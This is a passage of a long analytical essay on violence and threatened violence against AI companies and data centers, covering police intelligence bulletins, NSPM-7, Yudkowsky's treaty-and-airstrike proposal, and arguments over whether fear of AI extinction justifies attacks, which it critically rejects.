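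Most of the evidence consisted of online posts. One user wanted to "burn down" data centers, and an anarchist blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI". A Facebook meme joked about a moral duty to sabotage data centers, though commenters under it also discussed a proposed Amazon site as a "potential target". Those comments deserve more attention than the other examples, which are angry but vague, because they name a place. Moreno-Gama's alias came from "Butlerian Jihad", so such language can come from someone prosecutors later accuse of violence, but the phrase is also a common joke among people who have read *Dune* and dislike AI.

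The analysts then listed signs that the threat might be growing, including small acts of vandalism, "more disruptive First Amendment activity", calls for boycotts and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". Vandalism is a crime and could plausibly precede something worse, but complaining about an electricity bill is legal and common. The Intercept cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having data centers nearby, so a sign like this fits a huge number of people who will never attack anything.

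Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, said the bulletin treated protected speech as a breeding ground for something sinister. Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, answered that such assessments help officials stay aware of possible dangers and do not describe lawful speech as criminal. His distinction is fair, because a bulletin does not charge anyone with a crime, but officers who read it may treat the next crowded council meeting as a security problem. Officers had already arrested peaceful opponents of data centers at such meetings in 2026.

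Fusion centers have a poor record here. They have warned the police about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines, and more recently have circulated bulletins on critics of Flock, which makes license plate cameras. 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* reports that the centers use these bulletins to try to link political opponents of mass surveillance with vandals who destroy the cameras. Boguslaw made a similar point about AI in an interview with the journalist Chris Hedges, saying that the new categories could include a senior citizen who goes to a council meeting to oppose a data center. He was referring to how broad the wording is, and didn't give an example of an agency opening a file on such a person.

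The agencies nonetheless have a real problem. The shots at Gibson's home and the firebombing at Altman's came within five months of the Philadelphia bulletin. *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, an article in the homeland security trade publication HSToday, traces violence against technology to radical environmentalists of the 1970s and warns that AI is creating the conditions for more. An agency that ignored open calls to burn down data centers would look negligent if someone then set fire to one.

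It is less clear that scanning the internet for angry posts helps. The known warnings mostly came from people close to the suspect. Stop AI's members called the police about Kirchner, and a mother in Ohio reported her own son before the UFC event. Mills's team noticed Moreno-Gama's posts, but nobody has shown that an intelligence analyst did. Agencies may have stopped attacks without disclosing them, but the public evidence suggests they would do better to make it easy for friends and relatives to call than to collect complaints about utility bills.

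### National Security Presidential Memorandum 7

Campaigners worry more about the bulletins because of an order President Trump signed on September 25, 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, published as The White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), directs the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate political violence, the people who recruit for it, and the organizations and donors that aid it. It also directs the Treasury to trace the money and the tax authorities to ensure that no tax-exempt group finances such violence.

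The memorandum does not mention AI, data centers or technology. It lists anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity among the "common threads" of the violence it targets. Hedges overstates the text in summarizing it as an instruction to target anyone who holds such beliefs, since it orders investigations of crimes and of support for them. Still, an investigator looking for those threads could easily find anti-capitalism on the Philadelphia blog. ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) treats the order as a threat to civil society in general. Attorney General Pam Bondi sent prosecutors guidance on carrying out the order on December 4, 2025, according to Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*. The Philadelphia bulletin has the same date, but nothing public connects the two.

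The memorandum tells the attorney general to include "trespass" among the politically motivated acts that count as domestic terrorism priorities, alongside assault, swatting and destruction of property. That could cover civil disobedience such as Stop AI's blockades at OpenAI. A sit-in still doesn't meet the federal definition of terrorism, which requires acts dangerous to human life, and a president can't change that law by memorandum. The attorney general may recommend designating a group as a "domestic terrorist organization" only if its members' activities meet that definition. But an investigation can scare off donors and volunteers even if prosecutors never file a charge.

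A year later, officials used harsher language about opponents of AI. Raw Story's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026) reported that Trump was casting Americans who oppose AI and data centers as agents of China, and that a new Justice Department warning had raised fears of prosecutions. The memorandum had already directed investigators to look for illegal foreign influence behind groups that support domestic terrorism. There is no public sign that prosecutors have used the memorandum against a group that campaigns on AI.

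## Calls to stop AI by force and the replies to them

The Philadelphia analysts treated a wish to burn down data centers and complaints about electricity bills as signs of the same danger. People who argue about AI and force often blur equally important differences. Someone who wants a treaty on AI is asking for state enforcement, in which governments use or threaten force to uphold a law or treaty. Someone who calls developers murderers, or predicts that somebody will attack them, may not be asking anyone to do anything. Someone who calls for private violence is asking individuals to hurt people or destroy property themselves.

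### Four kinds of statement

The best-known call for state enforcement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME, which said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. According to Techdirt, Stop AI once proposed domestic enforcement, in a since-deleted plan that would have capped neural networks at 10^25 operations and sent violators to prison for life. Developers had already trained dozens of models above that level. The penalty is extreme, but imposing it would require a law and a conviction in court.

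Accusations of murder are common on both sides. Stop AI's account on X called Oliver Habryka a "pro-extinction murderer", though he runs LessWrong, a forum where many of the people most worried about AI write. AI enthusiasts accuse their opponents of the same thing. In a LessWrong discussion headed *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, a commenter argued that people who expect advanced AI to cure aging could see a 30-year ban as mass manslaughter or even murder. The commenter put the toll at 1.9 to 3.8 billion lives. About 60 million people die each year of all causes, so reaching even the lower figure requires counting nearly every death as a death from aging. Such accusations don't call for violence, though they may make it seem deserved.

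Predictions of violence are harder to interpret, because the same words can be a warning, an excuse or a threat. In December 2024 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of Stop AI, asked on X whether the group was creating the next Unabomber, meaning Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against technology. Coming from a critic, this was plainly a warning, but the meaning is less clear when a campaigner makes the prediction. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, asked campaigners to stop saying that violence is the "inevitable result" of failing to stop the AI companies, or that the companies brought it on themselves. Mowshowitz shares their fear of extinction and wants people to be able to talk about it.

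The clearest alleged call for private violence is a document that police say they took from Daniel Moreno-Gama, in which the author wrote of advocating that others kill. His public posts were much less direct. Lozano and Oyekanmi report that PauseAI counted 34 messages from him on its Discord server, and that none explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous".

Some of the bluntest suggestions of violence come from people who don't fear AI. Mowshowitz quotes an X user who asked Holly Elmore of PauseAI US why, if stopping AI was so important, she didn't "go bomb a data center". The user was probably mocking her, but someone already considering an attack could miss the sarcasm. Opponents of AI companies also receive threats. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, said an investor had called for violence against him.

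### Stop AI's language

Sam Kirchner demanded that a prosecutor charge OpenAI's executives with the "attempted murder of eight billion people", which is both an accusation and a call for state enforcement. He added that he wanted to get on the news. A prosecutor would struggle to prove intent to kill, since the executives say they are trying to avoid extinction. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggested a better comparison with drunk drivers, who go to jail for deaths they did not intend but could have foreseen. On that view developers are reckless, which is a serious charge but different from attempted murder.

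Stop AI often wrote as if OpenAI obviously intended to kill people. It described its blockades as an effort to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth", and its co-founder Guido Reichstadter wrote of the company, "These people want to see you dead." There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wants this. The claim also removes the main reason to try persuading the company's employees, since warning people about a danger won't stop them if they are creating it on purpose.

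Reichstadter came closest to endorsing killing in September 2024, when, according to Techdirt, he wrote that if people treated AI developers with a precaution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". The sentence presents killing developers as a reasonable response, though it isn't an instruction to shoot, and he may have had soldiers or police in mind. He is not known to have acted on it. His later protests consisted of blocking doors and a hunger strike, which put only himself at risk.

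City Journal describes the group's protests as full of references to death and murder. At one of them, someone in a robot costume with OpenAI's logo pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. The scene depicted what the group feared AI would do to people, not revenge on the people who build it. Still, a group that stages a mock execution outside an office should expect the people inside to feel threatened.

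Mowshowitz thinks campaigners should drop words like "murderer" and "evil" even when they believe the words are accurate. He doesn't object to saying that if anyone builds superintelligence everyone will die, because this describes cause and effect without blaming anyone. The distinction helps writers choose words, but it probably has less effect on listeners, because anyone who accepts that a company's product will kill their children, and that the company knows the risk, is likely to blame the company anyway.

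### Yudkowsky's 2023 article

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. He refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter because he thought the six-month pause it proposed was not enough. TIME gave him one day to write his alternative, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, and published it on March 29, 2023. The article soon came up at a White House press briefing, according to a forum post about it.

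The article called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap as algorithms improved. In the passage that made the article famous, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of such an exchange.

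Under this proposal, only governments would use force, but they could use it against countries that had never signed the agreement. Later summaries of the article, including friendly ones, often describe strikes on data centers that violate a treaty, which leaves out countries that never joined it.

Critics immediately called the article an incitement, and some, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, said that Yudkowsky was calling for violence. Futurism summarized his message as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase that would include a truck bombing by an individual, which the article does not call for. Others wrote that he wanted to bomb or even "nuke" data centers. Yudkowsky regards these as fabricated quotations. He is right that they leave out the role of governments, but "bombing" is otherwise a fair word for an airstrike.

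Yudkowsky answered within two days in notes he added to the article. In the first, he wrote that all law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail, and that he had named the force behind his treaty so that readers could decide whether the treaty justified that force. He then distinguished lawful from unlawful force with an example about a city councilor, three years before someone shot at Ron Gibson's front door. He thinks the rules that let neighbors block new buildings are wrong and admits that force backs them, but he doesn't endorse shooting a councilor who enforces them. He did not claim that lawful force is always good or unlawful force always bad. He wrote that one could make a case for John Brown, the abolitionist who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave revolt.

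In the second note, Yudkowsky said he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He had meant that a country might retaliate with them after a conventional strike on its data center. He wanted allies to announce in advance that they would strike despite that risk, because he thinks wars often start when one side misjudges what the other will fight over. His explanation fits the article's wording about running "some risk of nuclear exchange". He acknowledged that knowingly running that risk would still be an extraordinary policy.

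Yudkowsky also conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them. As a precedent for striking an outsider, he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* agreed with Israel's decision but pointed out that the attack was unlawful and that no treaty had authorized it. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned it. Osirak therefore shows that a state might bomb a facility it fears, but it is a poor precedent for lawful force, which Yudkowsky's argument required.

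The argument resumed after the firebombing in April 2026. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Liron Shapira debated John Alioto, an AI engineer who thinks the article's language helped create a dangerous climate. Shapira compared the proposal to a tree of possible outcomes, with one unfortunate branch ending in an airstrike. He granted that an airstrike is violence, but he thinks it is misleading to call the whole proposal a call for violence when its purpose is to prevent that outcome. He said this is standard for any strictly enforced treaty.

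Alioto replied that Shapira was defending a milder proposal than the one in print. The article made no exception for allies, people working inside the data center, or countries that had never agreed to the policy. He asked whether the Kremlin would be bombed too if the computers were under it. Alioto is right that the published proposal went further, because governments don't normally bomb countries to enforce treaties those countries never joined. But Shapira's larger point holds: a proposal for what allied governments should do under an agreed policy does not justify a private attack. Alioto himself said it made no sense to hold Shapira responsible for other people's crimes.

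### What Yudkowsky and MIRI have said since 2025

MIRI has since tried to turn the idea into legal text. Its Technical Governance Team helped draft a treaty that appears among the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Three days after the firebombing, Yudkowsky summarized the plan in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). Governments would gather the specialized chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centers, where people could use them only under international supervision.

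Most of that essay concerns the difference between a treaty and an attack. Yudkowsky thinks force by a well-run state is predictable, and people can avoid it by learning and following the rules. The victim of an attack by a stranger has no such choice. He wrote that under his proposal Altman would never need to fear "fire in the night", only the law, as everyone else does.

He has not softened the part about airstrikes. His new example was North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he says, the United States and China should warn it to shut the site down and, if diplomacy failed, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would support the strike despite that possibility. The essay describes the 2023 line as a way to protect an established ban from someone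 who defies it. That is a little narrower than his original wording, although the North Korean example suggests that he would still support striking a country that had never signed.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to have a superintelligence someday if people could properly steer it, because it might bring enormous abundance. The force in MIRI's proposal is therefore a way to delay superintelligence, possibly for a very long time, rather than to prevent it forever.

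Some people who share Yudkowsky's view of private violence doubt that his treaty would work. They point out that North Korea signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb anyway. Inspectors can look for the heat and radiation from uranium plants, but servers spread across many ordinary buildings are much harder to spot. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs, and a country may expect to win outright if it gets superintelligence first. Defenders answer that North Korea took 21 years from signing to its first test, and that even a treaty some countries evade could delay superintelligence by a decade. These doubts weaken the case for the treaty but don't strengthen the case for private attacks, because attackers would be even less able than inspectors to find hidden servers in other countries.

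A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but questioned whether governments provide it. In the English Civil War, Parliament justified fighting Charles I by saying that he had broken the law. States can also use force arbitrarily. This is a good objection to any rule that whatever a government does is lawful, but Yudkowsky limits his claim to states that function well. The objection gives much less support to an individual attacker, who acts without a parliament's backing and whose victims cannot know what rule they could have followed to stay safe.

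### From extinction to violence

Since the article appeared, people who don't believe in the danger have pressed an argument that would embarrass those who do. Mowshowitz collected many versions. One critic wrote that if AI leaders will probably cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified". Others called campaigners cowards for condemning violence, or told them to show the courage of their convictions. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

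1. AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. Private violence could prevent this.
3. If violence could prevent everyone's death, it is right to use it.
4. People who sincerely believed all this would use violence.

The critics conclude that campaigners who refrain from violence are insincere. Others see the same premises as a reason to fear the belief itself. According to The Verge, Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, called the firebombing the "logical outcome" of the book's thesis. Mowshowitz describes the result as a trap in which campaigners who support violence are treated as dangerous people who must be stopped, while those who oppose it are dismissed as insincere.

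Experts disagree about the first premise, and its unpleasant consequences don't settle whether it is true. Yudkowsky mocks the idea that extinction must be impossible because believing in it might lead someone to violence. Alioto attacks the premise directly. He thinks Shapira cannot justify his estimate of roughly 50% by 2050, which Shapira himself widens to a range of 10% to 90%, and that a policy based on an unsound estimate is also unsound.

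The level of risk affects how much people should be willing to sacrifice. In the LessWrong discussion, one person said Yudkowsky's proposals would be deranged at a risk of 1% but that at 50% "we all become Butlerian Jihadists", meaning supporters of a ban. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is still 80 million. Even certainty would not complete the argument, because the other three premises would still need to be established. AI executives, including Altman, have also made claims close to the first premise, and hardly anyone infers that they were either lying or obliged to attack their competitors.

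### Whether private violence could stop AI

Yudkowsky rejects the second premise. He writes that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and that if Google's founders closed its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, he says, the others would buy its chips. He doesn't think any researcher holds a secret that others couldn't find a few months later. When a lawmaker's office or similar group asked him about a national ban on new data centers, he answered that a superintelligence in another country could kill Americans just as easily.

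He contrasts this with climate change, where blocking one coal plant leaves slightly less carbon in the air. In his view, stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares an attacker to a parent who kills puppies because their child has cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, however sure the parent is of the diagnosis.

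Readers of the essay who opposed violence thought the comparison misrepresented how an attacker might reason, because Altman has some influence over AI while puppies have nothing to do with cancer. One reader suggested that an attacker might also hope to frighten others in the industry, since executives want money and prestige but don't want to die violently. This argument is better than the one Yudkowsky answers because it works even if every executive is replaceable. A delay could also be useful if governments used the time to agree on a treaty.

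Deterrence would have to work on a great many people, though, in China as well as California. AI companies can hire guards, and governments that consider AI vital to national security can move the work to military sites. Private attackers would then have to fight armies, which is much harder than winning a vote in Congress. Yudkowsky points out that if he were arrested for attacking an AI company, nobody who read the news would conclude that AI had stopped forever. His reply depends on the state of the industry, and he would need a different one if a single laboratory were years ahead and nobody could repeat its work.

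Violence could also destroy the support that a treaty needs. The advocate who had phoned AI companies about Kirchner warned that attacks would help critics discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. Attacks could also lead officials to treat AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. Soares, quoted by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, argued that if people kill for a cause, leaders who support it feel like cowards giving in to terrorists.

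Some supporters of faster AI development taunt their opponents by daring them to use violence. Yudkowsky tells young readers that these people would not do this if they thought violence would slow AI down, because they would be afraid of it. He therefore takes the taunts as evidence that violence would not work. This is clever but weak evidence, because someone who posts insults online may not have thought about the consequences.

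Some commenters on his essay doubted that violence backfires. They noted that the American revolutionaries and the founders of the Soviet Union won power by force, and that former members of the Weather Underground, a far-left group that bombed American government buildings in the 1970s, later held desirable university posts. Others replied that the members' careers don't show that the group achieved its goals, and that an 18th-century revolution is little evidence of what would work in a modern country with elections and working police. Studies of past movements are relevant to the dispute, though few of them involve a cause like this one.

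The objection that is harder to answer is that opponents of AI may face repression even if they stay nonviolent. Intelligence centers were already writing about "anti-technology extremists" before anyone threw a petrol bomb, so restraint has not kept campaigners out of their reports. But a series of killings would make prosecutors much more likely to use the September 2025 memorandum against campaigners. A campaign that needs governments to cooperate has more to lose from their hostility than one that hopes to overthrow them. This too is a judgment about facts, and a movement that had lost all hope of a treaty might judge differently.

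### Whether it would be right

Few people think that force is always wrong, since most accept police, armies and self-defense. Western law generally permits killing to protect others only if the threat is imminent and no lesser measure would stop it. A developer asleep at home is not an imminent threat, and campaigners can still lobby, vote and go to court. Someone who expects superintelligence may object that once the danger is imminent, it will be too late to stop it. But if a forecast of distant deaths were enough to justify violence, a person who thinks a ban on AI would kill billions could use the same rule to attack PauseAI. Each attacker would be sure that only the other's forecast was wrong, but a rule that permits both attacks can't be a good one.

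That certainty is a reason for doubt. Suppose that killing someone would save the world in one of every 1,000 cases where a person seriously considers it, and that people are very good judges, who recognize 99% of the real cases and wrongly see one in only 5% of the others. Among 100,000 people, 99 would be correctly convinced and 4,995 wrongly, so a convinced person would have about a 2% chance of being right. The numbers are invented, and one in 1,000 is probably generous, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact values. When real cases are very rare, most people who think they have found one are wrong. Isolation, anger and illness would make people worse judges than the example assumes.

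This reply holds whatever the chance of extinction, because it is a factual claim about how often people's judgment fails, not about AI. It is awkward for Yudkowsky, because a president who orders an airstrike on a foreign data center is also convinced that killing is justified. Governments have been badly mistaken before, as the United States was in 2003 when it invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. But a lone attacker usually consults nobody, while a government acting under a treaty would have to persuade allies, intelligence agencies and its own lawyers, any of whom might catch the mistake.

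Other campaigners reject the third premise outright. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) calls violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for" and says that Altman and his loved ones deserve to be safe. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), by Anthony Aguirre, calls the attack "utterly indefensible". Mowshowitz writes that such violence would be immoral even if it worked. On this view, murdering someone in his home is wrong whatever the consequences, so a campaigner can condemn it without knowing anything about chip supplies.

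An absolute rule against violence is hard to defend if the alternative is that everyone dies. Philosophers often imagine a case in which killing one innocent person would certainly save millions, and many people who normally reject murder hesitate to reject it there. If saving some number of lives would justify an exception, preventing extinction presumably would too. But the imagined case stipulates that the killing will work, which a real attacker never knows. Someone who would make an exception only for near-certain success can therefore still condemn every real attack, although that judgment depends partly on how likely attacks are to succeed. Someone who makes no exceptions has a more secure position, but must accept that following the rule could in principle let everyone die.

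Supporters of airstrikes on data centers can't base their opposition to private violence on a simple rule against killing innocent people, because technicians and cleaners would be in the buildings. One critic of Yudkowsky's proposal said he would not bomb a data center even if his government told him to, and so would not ask it to bomb one for him. Yudkowsky has to argue instead that a government acting under a public law may do things that a private person may not. Most people believe this about prisons and wars, but it makes his position on private violence less absolute than PauseAI's.

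That may be why his essay concentrates on results. A user of X called Accelerate Harder complained that people worried about extinction mainly condemn violence as ineffective, which is different from simply not wanting it. Yudkowsky explains that a moral argument might persuade good people but not others, while the fact that violence would not work gives everyone a reason to reject it. Mowshowitz adds that campaigners stress effectiveness because it is the less obvious point, since almost everyone already agrees that murder is wrong. Both explanations are reasonable. People who already believe that killing is justified most need a practical argument against it, and Moreno-Gama gave only practical reasons against it when Andy Mills interviewed him. But practical reasons can change with circumstances, so campaigners who believe violence is also wrong should say that too.

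### Whether people who refrain are insincere

The last premise fails even if the other three are true. People often do less than their beliefs seem to require because they are afraid, love their families or are reluctant to hurt anyone. Someone who believes that a donation could save a child's life but buys a new phone instead is probably still sincere in that belief. Most people who believe that abortion kills a human being have never attacked a clinic, and few of their opponents conclude that they secretly approve of abortion.

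The inference is also invalid. If four premises together imply violence and a campaigner refuses to use it, it follows only that the campaigner rejects at least one of them. The rejected premise could be that violence would work or that it would be right, but the critics assume without evidence that it must be the claim about extinction. Shapira's stated views are consistent. He puts the chance of catastrophe near 50%, wants a strictly enforced treaty and thinks the attack on Altman was inexcusable.

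Campaigners' actions are better evidence of their sincerity. Reichstadter went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's offices, and Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking OpenAI's entrance. People who were only pretending to be afraid would be unlikely to do either. These actions don't show that the fear is justified, but the accusation was that campaigners don't believe what they say.

Yudkowsky compares the movement with people in 1945 who feared that nuclear weapons would spread until somebody used them. He writes that they did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove how worried they were, because this would have solved nothing. They built a coalition and, eventually, an international system to limit the spread of the bomb. The comparison favors campaigners, since governments had already seen what a nuclear weapon does to a city, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence.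 But it answers the accusation that nonviolent campaigners do not really fear AI, because nobody today thinks the people of 1945 were only pretending to fear nuclear war.

Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* notes that the Islamic State used a vision of the end of the world to justify its brutality, because followers could believe that ordinary moral rules no longer applied. The worry is that a few listeners may draw the same conclusion about AI, however poor the argument for it. The logical replies don't remove this worry, because testing an argument's premises can't show how people will behave.

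## What leads to violence and what violence does to a cause

People who argue about AI and force usually assume they know whether warnings of extinction make some listeners violent and whether an attack helps or hurts the attacker's cause. Researchers have studied the second question for decades, mostly by looking at mass movements. They have hardly studied the first, although after the firebombing at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, many people spoke as if the answer were obvious.

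### The dispute over blame

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas have consequences. "This is not fun and games," he added, according to Fortune (2026). According to NonZero Newsletter, he linked the attack to the "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" held by "the Doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in disaster. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins also asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" but did not say whose. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told "doomers" to look at "what they have helped incite".

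Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making AI systems reflect human values, publicly disagreed with Lehane. He called the violence unjustified and thought a few bad actors may have encouraged it. But he said it was bad for public debate to lump all critics together and suggest that they shouldn't voice their concerns. Duffy reports that Wolfe softened his criticism after reading Lehane's full remarks, in which Lehane also acknowledged legitimate reasons to have questions about AI, so the two probably disagreed less than it first seemed.

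Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. He didn't think it was appropriate to blame the AI safety community, but he said people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. He wanted an ongoing effort to prevent radicalization. This seems right whatever caused the April attack, because a group can guard against a danger it didn't create.

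PauseAI argued that peaceful groups make violence less likely. Frightened people look for ways to act, it said, and without organized movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody urging restraint. Research on lone attackers gives this some support. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that in about 64% of cases friends or relatives knew of the person's intentions. A fellow group member who learns of such intentions can object or call the police.

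Daniel Moreno-Gama's case complicates PauseAI's argument, though. He had found two peaceful groups online and allegedly attacked anyway. PauseAI can reply that he never came to an event, but Sam Kirchner had colleagues, regular protests and a leading role, and he too allegedly gave up on nonviolence. A peaceful outlet can fail for these two and still restrain many other people, who don't make the news.

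The terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage put much of the blame on technology executives. According to The National, he told an audience at George Washington University that the trouble "comes from the AI evangelism". He argued that businessmen who describe AI as both disruptive and inevitable can make vulnerable listeners feel desperate. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) similarly criticized chief executives for alternating between saying AI will exterminate humanity and saying it will take everybody's job.

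Platformer also argued that people who think they can rein in AI companies through votes are much less likely to turn to violence, but it pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against a California safety bill and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying is a normal part of democratic politics, but people who keep losing to it may stop believing that politics works. Moreno-Gama's complaint to Andy Mills that the public had no vote on the companies' gamble hints at this.

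### Warnings from inside the industry

Blaming campaigners alone is also hard because the companies' own leaders and researchers warn of extinction. Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon", and in January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "humanity needs to wake up". By that autumn some laboratory staff were giving warnings much like PauseAI's. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. He was echoing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over the same fear. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

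Someone who had never heard of PauseAI could therefore have picked up the idea from the evening news, but Moreno-Gama said he learned it from Eliezer Yudkowsky's videos. After reading his Discord posts, Nirit Weiss-Blatt concluded that talk of existential risk had shaped his long radicalization. She is probably right about where his fear came from. It is much less certain that the fear was enough to lead to an attack, or that he would have stayed peaceful if he had worried about something else.

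If Hubinger's estimate is anywhere near correct, keeping quiet about it to avoid alarming a few dangerous people would do more harm than good. The practical question is whether people can give the warning in a way that makes violence less likely.

### Kaczynski and ITS

Tech Policy Press cites Ted Kaczynski as an example of how fear of the end times can lead to violence. Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, planted or mailed 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. His targets included computer scientists, geneticists and an airline executive. In 1995 he persuaded The Washington Post to print his manifesto by promising to stop killing people. The FBI caught him after his brother recognized the manifesto's ideas and style.

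Kaczynski's manifesto discusses intelligent machines taking over human decisions, but its main complaint is that industrial society robs people of freedom and purpose. He wanted to bring that society down, knowing that many people would die, so he was trying to cause a catastrophe more than to prevent one. In a 1971 journal entry, he wrote that he planned to kill out of personal revenge and did not expect to accomplish anything by it. A court-appointed psychiatrist later gave him a provisional diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, which he rejected. The record does not show how much his ideas, his resentments or any mental illness contributed to the bombings.

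Ted Kaczynski still has readers. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, says that being an anti-technology extremist while ignoring Kaczynski is "like being a communist without dealing with Marx". Lubrano thinks Kaczynski is more popular now than during his bombing campaign, partly because young people share his quotations without knowing much about what he did.

Individualistas Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS, roughly "individualists tending toward the wild") borrowed from Ted Kaczynski. In August 2011 it sent a parcel bomb to a nanotechnology researcher at a university campus outside Mexico City, injuring him and a colleague. In its statement, ITS cited "gray goo", a scenario from a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler in which tiny machines copy themselves until they have consumed all life on Earth. ITS is a closer parallel to the fear of superintelligence than Kaczynski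 is, because it used a scientist's extinction scenario to justify a bomb.

But ITS also believed that civilization was the enemy of wild nature, and gray goo was only one of its arguments. Within a few years it had stopped claiming to protect humanity and was celebrating attacks on ordinary people. Its statements are unreliable evidence, even of its own motives. In 2017 it claimed to have killed a student in Mexico City, but a court later convicted her boyfriend of the murder.

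### The Zizians

Critics of AI safety campaigners often cite the Zizians, a small group around a blogger named Jack "Ziz" LaSota. Techdirt calls them a doomer "murder cult". LaSota had been involved in the rationalist community, an online circle interested in reasoning and technology, where many people worry about AI. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reports that the violent deaths linked to the group had stopped after six.

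Two of the six dead were the group's associates. A landlord in Vallejo, California, shot one of them in 2022 during an alleged attack on him, and the other died in a shootout in Vermont in January 2025 that also killed a Border Patrol agent. The parents of one member, Michelle Zajko, were found shot dead in their Pennsylvania home. The sixth was the landlord, who was stabbed to death three days before the Vermont shootout. He had been the main witness against two members, and prosecutors allege that his killer wanted to stop him from testifying. MCAC's *Courtroom tensions flare as 'Zizian' cult murder case nears trial* reports that prosecutors blamed a friend of one of the defendants for the killing.

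Reporters disagree about what the group wanted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described the members as united by a belief that unregulated AI could destroy humanity. PBS said that their goals "aren't clear" and that their writings covered radical veganism and gender identity as well as AI. Tech Policy Press wrote that LaSota embraced violence to stop AI. None of the six people who died is known to have been killed because of work on AI, and killing a landlord doesn't slow AI development. The alleged killings therefore don't count as anti-AI attacks, even if every member feared superintelligence.

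The belief may still have had an indirect effect, by making it easier for members of a small, isolated group to set ordinary rules aside. But the group's views on animals could have had the same effect, since a person who considers meat-eating mass murder also thinks the stakes are enormous. In January 2026, seven members were in jail in three states, fighting the charges against them. One was out on bail by late February, according to *'Zizian' cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026). It is unclear how the cases have gone since.

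### What research on anti-technology extremism adds

In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) divides this violence into attacks on people who represent technology and attacks on infrastructure. An attacker who targets a famous executive wants attention and imitators, while someone who cuts a power line may hope to make a whole system fail. Most people hadn't heard of these attacks before April 2026, partly because few have killed anyone.

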